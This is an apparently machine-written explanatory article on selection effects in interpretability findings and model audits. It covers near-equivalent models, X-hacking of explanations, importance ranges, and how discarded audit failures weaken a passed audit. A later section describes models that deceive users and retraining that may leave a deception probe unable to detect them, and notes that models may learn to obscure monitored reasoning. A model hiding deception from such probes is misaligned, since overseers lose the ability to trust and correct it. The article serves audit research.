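# Selection effects in interpretability findings and the trustworthiness of model audits

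## Interpretability findings, audits and near-equivalent models

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Its findings include rankings of the inputs that matter most to a credit score and maps of the components inside a language model that produce some behaviour. Developers cite such findings as evidence that a model is fair or safe, and auditors check them. Developers and auditors both have to account for selection effects, which are distortions that arise when someone chooses the reported result from many possible results, partly for what it shows. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. The opportunity nearly always exists, because many models usually fit the same dataset with about equal accuracy, and a single model usually has several possible explanations.

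Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a fictional lender, Bob, whose model decides on loans from the applicant's income, gender and years worked. The model turns Alice down, and she asks for an explanation. Bob generates several but tells her only that she would have got the loan with 10,000 more in income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had identified as male, which is an equally valid explanation of the same decision.

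Both statements are true of the model, but Bob gives Alice only the one that supports passing it. He withholds the one about gender, which would be grounds for failing it. Bob had also said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, and by that rule he should have given her the one about gender.

When someone has chosen a favourable explanation, how much it proves depends on how many others they could have chosen and how much of the selection an outsider can see.

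### Kinds of finding

Alice received a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. A refusal usually has many such explanations. As Hinns and colleagues explain, practitioners rank them by proximity (how small the change is), sparsity (how few features it touches) or plausibility (how much the altered applicant resembles a real one), and these criteria often favour different explanations.

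Feature importance is a score for how much a model's output depends on one input variable. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) shuffle the variable so that it carries no information about the outcome, then divide the model's new loss (a measure of prediction error) by its old loss. If shuffling incomes among applicants doubles a loan model's loss, the model's reliance on income is 2. A value of 1 means no reliance.

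SHAP values are feature-importance scores that divide a prediction among the input variables using a rule from cooperative game theory. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as considering all combinations of features and measuring how the prediction changes. Suppose a loan model scores an applicant at 50 with neither income nor job type known, 60 with income alone, 54 with job type alone, and 70 with both. Income adds 10 points if it is included first and 16 if second, so its SHAP value is the average, 13. Job type adds 4 or 10, so its value is 7. The two values sum to 20, the difference between the scores with both features and with neither.

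A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one and used to explain it. A bank might publish a short decision tree that agrees with its neural network on 95% of applications. The tree is easy to read, but it explains the network only to the extent that the two agree.

Other findings come from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from activations, such as whether the author of a CV is a woman. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, stress that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and that the model may not use it. They also cite work in which probes scored well on randomised embeddings, which contain nothing learned in training. That comparison is an example of a null test, which compares a finding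 with the same method's result where the claimed mechanism is known to be absent. Researchers can also run a method on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, to see whether the method detects that behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then label the features, such as a well-known one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Madsen and colleagues object that a feature can help reconstruct an activation without contributing to the original network's prediction. They have an interest in this objection because they work at Guide Labs, which builds an alternative to such after-the-fact methods, but the objection holds whether or not their alternative works.

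A circuit is a subset of a network's components claimed to produce a particular behaviour. For example, a circuit might consist of the few attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) that carry a name from the start of a sentence to its end. Researchers typically test the claim by disabling the other components and checking that the behaviour persists. More than one subset can pass this test.

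All these findings can be assessed for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and identifiability, which means that only one explanation satisfies the stated criteria. Selection is possible when identifiability is missing. Each of Bob's explanations was faithful but partial, and he could choose among them because they all met the criterion of "a change that would have reversed the decision".

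### Near-equivalent models

Near-equivalent models are models whose performance on a task differs by no more than a stated tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose loss lies within that tolerance of the best. Poiret and colleagues write it as

R(F, f\*, ε) = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the loss, f\* is the best model in the class and ε is the tolerance. If the best loan model has a loss of 0.200 and ε is 0.010, every model at 0.210 or below belongs to the set. Since no model falls below 0.200, any two members are within 0.010 of each other.

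Definitions of near-equivalent models differ in which models they include. Fisher and colleagues compare models with a reference model, which may be a decision rule already in use at a hospital, so a weaker reference admits more models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets the threshold on training loss, whereas *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses loss on validation data that the models did not train on. To interpret a developer's claim that two models are "equally good", an auditor needs to know the model class, the data and the tolerance.

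The statistician Leo Breiman gave the phenomenon its name. Breiman (2001) took it from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four people testify about the same incident, report the same facts and give very different accounts of what happened. His main example is a linear regression that may use any five of 30 variables. About 140,000 subsets compete, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three possible equations of this kind:

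- one with variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27
- one with variables 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22
- one with variables 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28

Only variable 8 appears in more than one model, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2. Three competent analysts could each publish a different one of these models and disagree almost completely about which variables matter.

The equations are illustrations, but Breiman had seen the effect in practice. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random initial weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

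Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that analysts cannot determine which model generated their data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) applies this point to explanations, arguing that without further structure, the data underdetermine any explanation based on a single model.

Large networks have far more adjustable weights than their training data can determine, so many near-equivalent models fit the data about equally well. Which of these models training produces depends partly on random starting values and the order of the data. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a change as small as a new random seed, the number that fixes those random choices, gave models with identical test performance but significantly different behaviour. Such differences may appear only when conditions change. *Certifying Interventional Agreement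 Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that predictors with equivalent results on held-out data diverged under stress tests.

Nobody can list all the near-equivalents of a large network. Algorithms can list them for some simple classes of model, including certain decision trees, according to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025). For neural networks, researchers have to search or sample, for example by perturbing the weights or retraining with new seeds. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls the models found this way an empirical Rashomon set. Such a sample tends to understate how much someone could change the explanation by selecting a different model, because the full set may contain more extreme explanations, favourable or unfavourable, than a sample of 50 retrained networks.

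Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single importance score. Their "model class reliance" gives the lowest and highest importance of a variable across the models in the Rashomon set. A range of 1.0 to 2.5 for gender would mean that one good model ignores gender while another relies on it heavily. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk of reoffending, by fitting models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relies on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS does. They left computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

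More data can reduce the disagreement between explanations. Poiret and colleagues compared SHAP values across high-performing models on five public datasets. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training samples and converged as the number of samples grew. They left neural networks for later work, so the result offers some reassurance about tabular models but little evidence about language models.

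### Selection with and without intent

This problem is closely related to p-hacking in statistics. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% significance level gives a false positive one time in 20. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of nonexistent effects therefore has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. If only that result is published, readers cannot distinguish it from a real discovery. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, describe p-hacking as reporting only the analyses that yield significance, and they use the term X-hacking for deliberately searching for a model with a desired explanation and acceptable accuracy.

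Sharma and colleagues, citing the statisticians Gelman and Loken, note that any choice that depends on the data rather than on a plan fixed beforehand is open to selection effects, whether or not anyone wishes to mislead. For example, an analyst's first loan model ranks postcode above income. That looks wrong to her, so she examines how the code treats missing incomes, finds a better method and retrains the model. Income now ranks first, and she stops there. Every step is defensible, but she would not have looked at the missing incomes if income had ranked first originally. Her readers see only the final model and its sensible ranking. Someone searching deliberately can try thousands of models and so reach a result much further from the typical one. Motive matters a great deal for blame, but the weight of the evidence depends on how many results the analyst could have reported and what made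 her stop.

Her case also differs from Bob's because she chose among models, while he chose among explanations of a fixed model. Both choices are part of what Hinns and colleagues call the explanation specification, meaning the models, data, explanation method and ranking rule used to produce a reported explanation. Ten candidate models and five explanation methods give up to 50 explanations of one refusal.

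When the model is fixed, a withheld explanation describes the system that refused Alice. But when a developer chooses among several models and deploys the chosen one, the reported explanation may be entirely faithful to the system in use. The choice may even be beneficial. *Interpretable Machine Learning* treats the Rashomon set as an opportunity, because a developer can choose from equally accurate models one that is also fair or easy to understand. Claims that go beyond the chosen model, such as that gender has no bearing on repayment or that a developer's training process reliably yields models that ignore gender, also require evidence from the rejected models.

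### What an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that its stated information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Because the developer builds the model and supplies the evidence that the auditor checks, the developer makes most of the choices described above. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI systems rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

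An auditor's options here depend on their access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access "black-box" when the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. That would be enough in Alice's case, because resubmitting her application with the gender field changed turns the refusal into an approval. But someone has to think of that query, and a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) regards query access as the minimum for an audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. With queries alone, an auditor can search for counterfactuals or fit a surrogate, but has to rely on the developer's claims about probes, circuits and sparse autoencoder features.

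With access to the weights, or "white-box" access, an auditor can read the model's activations and fine-tune it (train it further). The auditor can then rerun the developer's probe, look for a second circuit, or use fine-tuning to search for dormant harmful capabilities. "Grey-box" access is partial, and might include output probabilities or some of the activations. But even white-box access to one model does not show whether the developer trained one candidate or 200.

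To count the discarded models and compare the reported explanation with the unreported ones, an auditor needs a complete development record. Casper and colleagues call access to this record "outside-the-box" access, and it covers source code, documentation, training settings, training data and the results of internal evaluations. The developer keeps the record, however, so the auditor also has to verify that it is complete. Without the model's weights, the auditor can read about a test but not repeat it. The access labels can also mislead because papers define them differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the source code and the training procedure in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count them as part of the development record.

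Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators frequently can query a model but cannot see its internals, get limited information that they often cannot verify, and have days when they could use weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate quantities, and the lowest of their three access levels combines queries with minimal information. An auditor at that level can test some of the explanations a developer provides, but has almost no way to learn which others the developer set aside.

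## Choosing a model for the explanation it gives

A developer who wants a particular explanation can train several models, keep the accurate ones and deploy the one whose explanation they like best, without altering any of them after training. How much choice this gives them depends largely on the data. When two inputs carry much of the same information, a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well, but its explanation will depend on which one it uses.

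### Two inputs with the same information

Suppose a lender predicts how much an applicant can repay, y, from the applicant's income, x1, and the average income in their neighbourhood, x2. In truth, y equals x1 plus random noise, and the neighbourhood has no effect of its own. But people with high incomes tend to live near each other, so the two inputs have a correlation of ρ. Both inputs have a variance of 1. The lender's model is

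w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2

The best model has w = 1 and ignores the neighbourhood. For any other w, the prediction error is the noise plus (1 − w)(x1 − x2). The noise is independent of the inputs, so the variances of the two parts add up. The variance of x1 − x2 is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ). The expected squared error therefore exceeds the minimum by

(1 − w)² · 2(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, this excess is 0.1·(1 − w)². If the lender accepts any model with an excess of up to 0.03, then (1 − w)² can be as large as 0.3, and w can fall to about 0.45. Income then loses over half its weight, and the neighbourhood ranks first with a weight of about 0.55, even though it doesn't affect the outcome. If the noise has a variance of 1, the squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.03.

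Moving the weight the other way, to w = 1.55, gives the same excess and a neighbourhood weight of −0.55. The lender can therefore choose among models in which a richer neighbourhood raises the prediction, lowers it or makes no difference, all within 3% of the lowest error.

The room for choice grows quickly as the correlation approaches 1:

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | Lowest weight on x1 | Highest weight on x2 |
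|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | −0.22 | 1.22 |

Above a correlation of 0.985, the lender can drop income from the model altogether.

Each of these models can have a faithful explanation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that when models make similar predictions through different internal mechanisms, their explanations ought to differ. That seems right, but it means that a more faithful explanation method would show the differences between the lender's models more accurately and still let the lender choose among them.

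Near-equivalent models can also disagree about individual people. If two models are each wrong about 10% of applicants, but not the same applicants, they disagree about 20% of them. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, cite a general bound on this disagreement. If the best model has an error rate of L, a model within ε of it can disagree with it on at most 2L + ε of the cases. At an error rate of 25%, the limit is about half the dataset.

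Fairness measures add up predictions over groups, so they can vary too. Langlade and colleagues first found the lowest error rate that any model in a class could reach, then used a solver to find the models with the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure among those close to that rate. They did this for scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points per applicant, and for decision diagrams, which are similar to decision trees. Some models within 1% of the best training accuracy strongly favoured a protected group, and others clearly disadvantaged it. Limiting the number of features or nodes narrowed the range, but sometimes harmed particular subgroups. Because accuracy was measured on the training data, some of the extreme models may do worse on new applicants.

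### How many models to try

Suppose a share p of the acceptable models gives the explanation that a developer wants. If the developer tries k of them independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of acceptable models give the desired explanation (p = 5%) and someone tries 20 models (k = 20), the chance of finding at least one that gives it is 64%. This is the same as the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests of nonexistent effects at the 5% level. Reaching 95% takes 59 tries. If only 1% of acceptable models give the desired explanation, it takes 299, which is a lot for a person working by hand but not for a program that trains small models overnight.

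The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but often they aren't. Twenty copies of a network that differ only in their random seed may all have similar explanations, so they may count as far fewer than 20 independent tries. A developer who uses each result to decide what to train next can also raise p. If that takes p from 5% to 15%, at least one of 20 tries will succeed 96% of the time, though no number of tries is enough if p is zero.

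The value of p is therefore what matters most, and it has to come from experiments.

### The X-hacking experiments

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) groups X-hacking with "fairwashing", "fairness hacking" and "D-hacking". All four terms refer to searching among models, explanations or evaluation choices until one gives the desired result. Sharma and colleagues tested how well such a search works on 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, covering subjects such as credit risk, heart disease and software defects.

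For each dataset, they trained a baseline model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) with the software's default settings. They computed its SHAP values and noted which feature had the largest average. They called another model "defensible" if it was at least as accurate as the baseline, and looked for defensible models in which the baseline's top feature was not among the top three.

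In their first search, Sharma and colleagues ran auto-sklearn, a program that automatically tries combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, for one hour on each dataset. The program optimized only for accuracy, and they examined the SHAP values afterwards. For about a third of the datasets, they found no better model that displaced the top feature. For a similar share, almost every better model displaced it. So p is close to zero for some datasets and close to one for others.

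When almost every more accurate model disagrees with the baseline, an analyst who replaces a default random forest with a more accurate model will get a different explanation without looking for one. It is also unclear in these cases which explanation deserves suspicion. The baseline's ranking is the unusual one, and an analyst who liked it could justify keeping it by saying that they had used the default settings.

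Selection can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. In the heart-disease data, Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the SHAP values for height in each model. Some models that were more accurate than the baseline had a downward slope, which an analyst could present as evidence that being tall lowers the risk. The baseline and other models had an upward slope or none.

For the second, directed search, Sharma and colleagues built their own system to find models with both high accuracy and a low average SHAP value for a chosen feature. They targeted the baseline's top four features in each dataset, 92 in total, and gave the system 12 hours. They compared random sampling with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which model to train next.

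Sharma and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation was on average three times faster for most features. In the underlying figures, it matched random sampling's best result an average of three hours earlier on the features where it did better, while random sampling was ahead by about 55 minutes on the rest. These two leads describe different features, so their ratio doesn't really measure how much faster one method is.

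For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that these features are robust to X-hacking. But whether a model is defensible depends on its accuracy, so a search can also fail because the baseline is hard to beat. Each dataset contributed four features, so five datasets with an unbeatable baseline would produce exactly 20 failures. A feature in such a dataset might still lose its importance if the auditor accepted models slightly less accurate than the baseline.

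The most important comparison for audits is how long each search took to produce a usable model. In 15 of the 23 datasets, the directed search displaced the top feature within an hour. It took less than six minutes in 14 of these, and the median over all 15 was 47 seconds. Times ranged from three seconds on a breast-cancer dataset to 55 minutes on a credit-risk dataset. Sharma and colleagues had a cluster with up to 192 processors, so the same search would take longer on a laptop, but most people could still run it.

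The heart-disease data also show why a failed undirected search is weak evidence that an explanation is stable. In the undirected search, the importance of the top three features barely varied across models, and Sharma and colleagues suggested that the top feature might be difficult to displace. The directed search displaced it in 24 seconds. An auditor who had trained a few hundred models without a target could have concluded that the explanation was stable.

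These results may overstate the problem. A default random forest is a low bar for accuracy, and an auditor who insisted on accuracy close to the best available would rule out some of the models that passed. Sharma and colleagues also estimated SHAP values from only 100 test cases per dataset. Such estimates are noisy, so in some models the top feature may have dropped to fourth place by chance. The results may also understate the problem, because the search had to push one specific feature out of the top three, whereas a real developer might accept any of several favourable explanations.

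Sharma and colleagues show that X-hacking is feasible and takes few resources on ordinary tabular data, but they present no case of it "in the wild". One would expect no known cases even if developers were doing it, because the chosen model is legitimate and the developer usually discards the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could rerun the search and see where the reported explanation falls among the results.

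### When a feature is redundant

To find out why some features' attributions are hard to change, Sharma and colleagues used simulated data, where they knew how the features were related. When two features overlapped, as income and neighbourhood do in the lender's case, they could shift importance from one to the other without losing accuracy. They also compared a feature whose information was repeated in other variables with one whose information was not. They could reverse the sign of the first feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy, but not the second's.

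They conclude that if all the input features are independent of one another, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy. The accuracy condition matters to an auditor, because tolerating even a small loss of accuracy allows some manipulation when the features are independent. In the lender's example with ρ = 0, a model that ignores the neighbourhood and gives income a weight of 0.83 instead of 1 stays within the tolerance of 0.03. This distortion is small, however, and income still ranks first.

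Features are rarely independent in the datasets that people audit. Income correlates with education, postcode and age, and a medical record may contain five measurements of roughly the same condition. The protected characteristics that auditors care about most tend to have many proxies. A lender who wants gender to look unimportant can often find a model that gets the same information from occupation and working hours. That model may treat women the same way as a model that uses gender openly.

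### A score for explanation hackability

If the danger varies so much between datasets, it would help to measure it before relying on an explanation. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a score for this purpose, which they call explanation hackability. For each feature, they calculate the share of near-equivalent models that rank it among the k most important. They take the highest of these shares and subtract it from 1:

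XHack = 1 − (highest share for any feature)

Suppose k is 3 and income is the feature the models agree on most. If 40% of the near-equivalent models rank income in their top three, the score is 0.6. If they all do, the score is 0, and Woźnica and colleagues write that "no narrative manipulation is possible" without sacrificing performance.

This claim is too strong. Suppose 100 near-equivalent loan models all rank income first, so the score is 0, but 50 of them rank gender second and the other 50 rank it ninth. A lender who wants to show that gender hardly matters can pick from the second group without losing accuracy. Agreement on one feature doesn't prevent anyone from manipulating the others, and the shared feature is likely to be uncontroversial, such as income. Agreement also doesn't fix the shared feature's position, since income could be first in one model and third in another.

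A score of 0 means that at least one feature stays in the top k whichever model someone chooses from the set. A score above 0 means that every feature falls outside the top k in at least one of these near-equivalent models. The score is useful, but it describes only the most stable feature, and an auditor usually has a particular feature in mind.

Woźnica and colleagues describe a score of 1 as the case in which a developer can support any narrative, but no dataset can reach that score. Every model puts exactly k features in its top k, so the average share across d features is k/d. The highest share must be at least that large, which limits the score to 1 − k/d. When k = 3, the limit is 0.7 with ten features and 0.25 with four. Comparing scores between datasets with different numbers of features can therefore be misleading.

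A better use of the same calculation is to report the share for the feature in question. If half the models rank gender in their top three, p, the chance that a randomly chosen model leaves it out, is one half. Two independent tries will then find at least one such model 75% of the time. Even this measures only how easily a developer could find a favourable model by chance. If 99 out of 100 models rank gender in their top three, a developer can use a program that lists all the models by feature importance to find the remaining one immediately.

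Woźnica and colleagues used their score to compare AutoGluon and H2O, two AutoML packages (programs that automate model building, like auto-sklearn), on 28 datasets. For most datasets, AutoGluon's scores were close to 0 at small tolerances, while H2O's were markedly higher and more variable. They attribute the difference to how each package builds models, and conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking.

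Part of the gap may come from the measurements. For AutoGluon, Woźnica and colleagues computed importance for every model by shuffling each feature. For H2O, they did this for most models but used the internal weights for neural networks, and two methods can rank the same model's features differently. Neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-equivalent models at the smallest tolerance and 29.9% at a tolerance of 0.15. Woźnica and colleagues also capped H2O at 20 models because larger runs exhausted the server's memory. The cap probably didn't inflate H2O's scores, because models agree more easily in a small set (a set of one model always scores 0), but it means the comparison is between two particular configurations.

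AutoGluon's low scores aren't entirely reassuring either. It produced more near-equivalent models than H2O, and many of them made similar predictions. Because every model counts equally, a large group of similar models pushes the score towards 0, even though a developer could still choose one of the few that disagree.

### Reporting a range of importance

Model class reliance, the range of importance that Fisher and colleagues propose reporting, avoids this difficulty because it looks at the extremes instead of the proportions:

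[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in the Rashomon set

MR(f) is how much model f relies on the variable, measured by shuffling as before. A low maximum means no good model in the class relies much on the variable. A high minimum means every good model in the class relies on it heavily.

Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for linear models, and it's easy to apply to the lender. With a correlation of 0.95 and a noise variance of 1, the reliance on income is 1 + 2w(1 − 0.95(1 − w)) / L, where L is the model's squared error. Three of the lender's models compare as follows:

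| Weight on income | Squared error | Reliance on income | Reliance on neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.55 | 1.03 | 5.57 | 1.55 |

A lender who reports one model can choose it to give any figure for income between 1.42 and 5.57. Reporting model class reliance means giving that whole range, along with 1.00 to 1.55 for the neighbourhood, so the lender can't improve the result by choosing a different model. The two ranges overlap, so at this tolerance accuracy alone doesn't settle which input matters more.

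Fisher and colleagues find the ends of the range without listing the models. They search for the model that minimises a weighted sum of the normal loss and the shuffled loss, and adjust the weighting until they have bounds on the reliance of every model within the tolerance. This works well when the loss is convex, as it is for linear regression, because any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum.

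Their analysis of COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, used records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and accepted models whose loss was within about 10% of the reference model's. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. These ranges don't overlap, so every accepted model relied more on the second group than on the first. The reference model's reliance on race and sex was 1.09, and reporting only that figure would have hidden that an acceptable model's could be as high as 1.56.

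Sampling error makes the conclusion a little less firm, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Fisher and colleagues resampled the data and got intervals of 1.00 to 1.73 for race and sex and 1.62 to 3.96 for the other group.

The range also depends on the class of models used to compute it. Because of the constraints that Fisher and colleagues placed on the class, no model in it, accurate or not, could have a reliance above 3.61, the upper limit of the range. A less constrained class might have given a higher limit. In simulations that fitted linear models to a curved relationship, their intervals remained reliable under moderate curvature, where a standard method had begun to fail, but missed the true value when the curvature was strong. More data tended to make these errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

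The analyst should fix the tolerance in advance, as the theory requires for the class and the reference model. A developer who picks them after seeing the results can select a range much as they could have selected a model. In the lender's case, cutting the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.003 raises the lowest weight on income from 0.45 to 0.83, and the developer could defend either tolerance.

Fisher and colleagues offer a second measure for correlated variables, conditional model reliance. It shuffles a variable only among cases that match on the other variables, which isolates the information that the variable alone provides. For the lender, this means swapping incomes among applicants from equally rich neighbourhoods. Reliance on income then ranges only from 1.09 to 1.29. Reliance on the neighbourhood is exactly 1.00 in every model, because once income is known, the neighbourhood adds no information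 about repayment.

Conditional reliance gives the neighbourhood the same score whichever model the lender picks, because it describes the information in the data more than the workings of the model. But the lender's model with w = 0.45 gives most of its weight to the neighbourhood, so two applicants with the same income get different predictions if they live in different places. If the law forbids lenders to use the neighbourhood, an auditor needs to know this, and a conditional reliance of 1.00 would conceal it. Conditional reliance is also harder to estimate, because with many variables few cases match.

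Averaging over near-equivalent models can cause a similar confusion. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes such an analysis for models that predict reoffending within two years. SHAP values ranked race as important in the single best model. Across 350 nearly optimal models, the average importance of race was not significantly different from zero, while age went from least important to moderately important. The average is a reasonable answer to whether predicting reoffending requires race, but it doesn't show whether the model that scored a particular defendant relied on race. If a court had adopted the single best model, the defendant's score would have come from a model that did.

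## What a passed audit shows when failed candidates are discarded

Developers can also use the audit to choose a model. They train a candidate, audit it, discard it if it fails, and train another until one passes. The released model did pass, and they can show anyone the results, but how much the pass proves depends partly on the discarded candidates, which nobody outside the company saw.

### The chance that a passing model is flawed

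Suppose an audit for a flaw, such as a hidden tendency to deceive users, misses 20% of flawed models and passes 95% of sound ones. If a careful training process produces flawed candidates 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The audit passes 20 of the flawed models and 855 of the sound ones, so 2.3% of the 875 passing models are flawed.

If a poor process produces flawed candidates 90% of the time, 180 flawed models and 95 sound ones pass, so 65% of the passing models are flawed. The audit and the certificate are the same in both cases.

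If the auditor knows which process the developer uses and the candidates are independent, earlier failures don't change the chance that a passing model is flawed. A model from the careful process that passes after four others have failed still has a 2.3% chance of being flawed. But the auditor usually doesn't know the process, and each failure is evidence that it is the poor one, because candidates from the poor process fail 72.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the careful process.

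An auditor who starts out thinking the two processes equally likely should update as follows:

| Failures before the pass | Chance that the process is the poor one | Chance that the passing model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 17% |
| 1 | 65% | 43% |
| 2 | 91% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 64% |

Now suppose the developer will keep testing candidates until one passes, and will report only the pass. Either process would eventually produce a pass, so the auditor cannot infer from the pass which process the developer used. The chance of a flaw is then the average of 2.3% and 65%, or 34%, which is twice the 17% an auditor would get by assuming that the first candidate had passed.

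This also hurts a developer whose first candidate passed. Unless they can prove it did, a careful auditor has to assume their model has the same 34% chance of a flaw as everyone else's.

### When the candidates are related

These figures assume that the process produces each candidate independently and that the audit's errors on different candidates are unrelated. These assumptions rarely hold in practice, because developers often fine-tune several candidates from one base model, and a flaw in the base can carry over to all of them.

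In the extreme case, four candidates share a base, and either all of them have the flaw or none do. Suppose the base has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the first three candidates fail the audit and the fourth passes. If the base were sound, each candidate would have only a 5% chance of failing, so the chance of three failures in a row would be 1 in 8,000. The passing model therefore has a 99% chance of being flawed, compared with 2.3% for independent candidates from the careful process.

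A developer might also resubmit the same model. If the audit's result varies by chance from run to run, a flawed model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, by the previous section's formula for repeated tries. If 10% of models are flawed, a model that passes this way has about a 7% chance of being flawed.

More often, the developer changes the candidate in response to the test. This can make a pass more or less reliable, depending on what the change does. Suppose a candidate is known to be flawed, and retraining removes the flaw 60% of the time. If the audit works as well as before, a pass after retraining leaves a 12% chance that the flaw is still there. But if, in half of the cases where the flaw remains, retraining removes the sign that the audit looks for, those models always pass, and the chance of a flaw after a pass rises to 30%.

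A developer might retrain a model until a probe for deception stops responding. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now represent deception in a way that the probe can't detect. Repeated monitoring can create some of the same pressure to evade detection even if nobody trains against the monitor, because developers tend to keep whatever it doesn't flag. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites evidence that models might learn to obscure their reasoning under realistic conditions.

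### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-measured case of developers choosing among hidden candidates involves benchmark scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, rather than interpretability findings. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's skill from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

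Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers could test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In contests collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs.

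These counts show how much opportunity the providers had to select a high score, but not how much they gained from it. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' final scores, so they estimated the gain in other ways. Each score depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores will on average be higher than a single score. In their simulations, a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's provider could choose among variants. The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, but more variants should give a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation.

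Their experiment on the live site is easier to interpret. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. But a provider who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

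They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, although the margins of error overlap here too.

A provider can reasonably defend picking the best of several variants as ordinary product development, since users benefit if the chosen variant is better and the provider releases it. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. But this doesn't justify the part of the score that comes from luck, which disappears when someone tests the model again. The defense also fails if the provider releases a different version, and Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard matched the public one.

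Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of their experience submitting its models. They therefore have an interest in the result, but other researchers could repeat the test with identical copies. The paper's first recommendation was that the site publish every score, including those of private variants.

An interpretability audit may be more or less open to this kind of selection than a leaderboard. A probe run on fixed data gives the same result each time, so resubmitting an identical model gains nothing. But an audit may also involve dozens of judgements about which features or components to examine, and each could come out differently for a near-identical candidate. The point gains seen on the Arena can't be used to estimate how much selection would change the results of a probe or circuit analysis.

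### What OpenAI's system cards disclose

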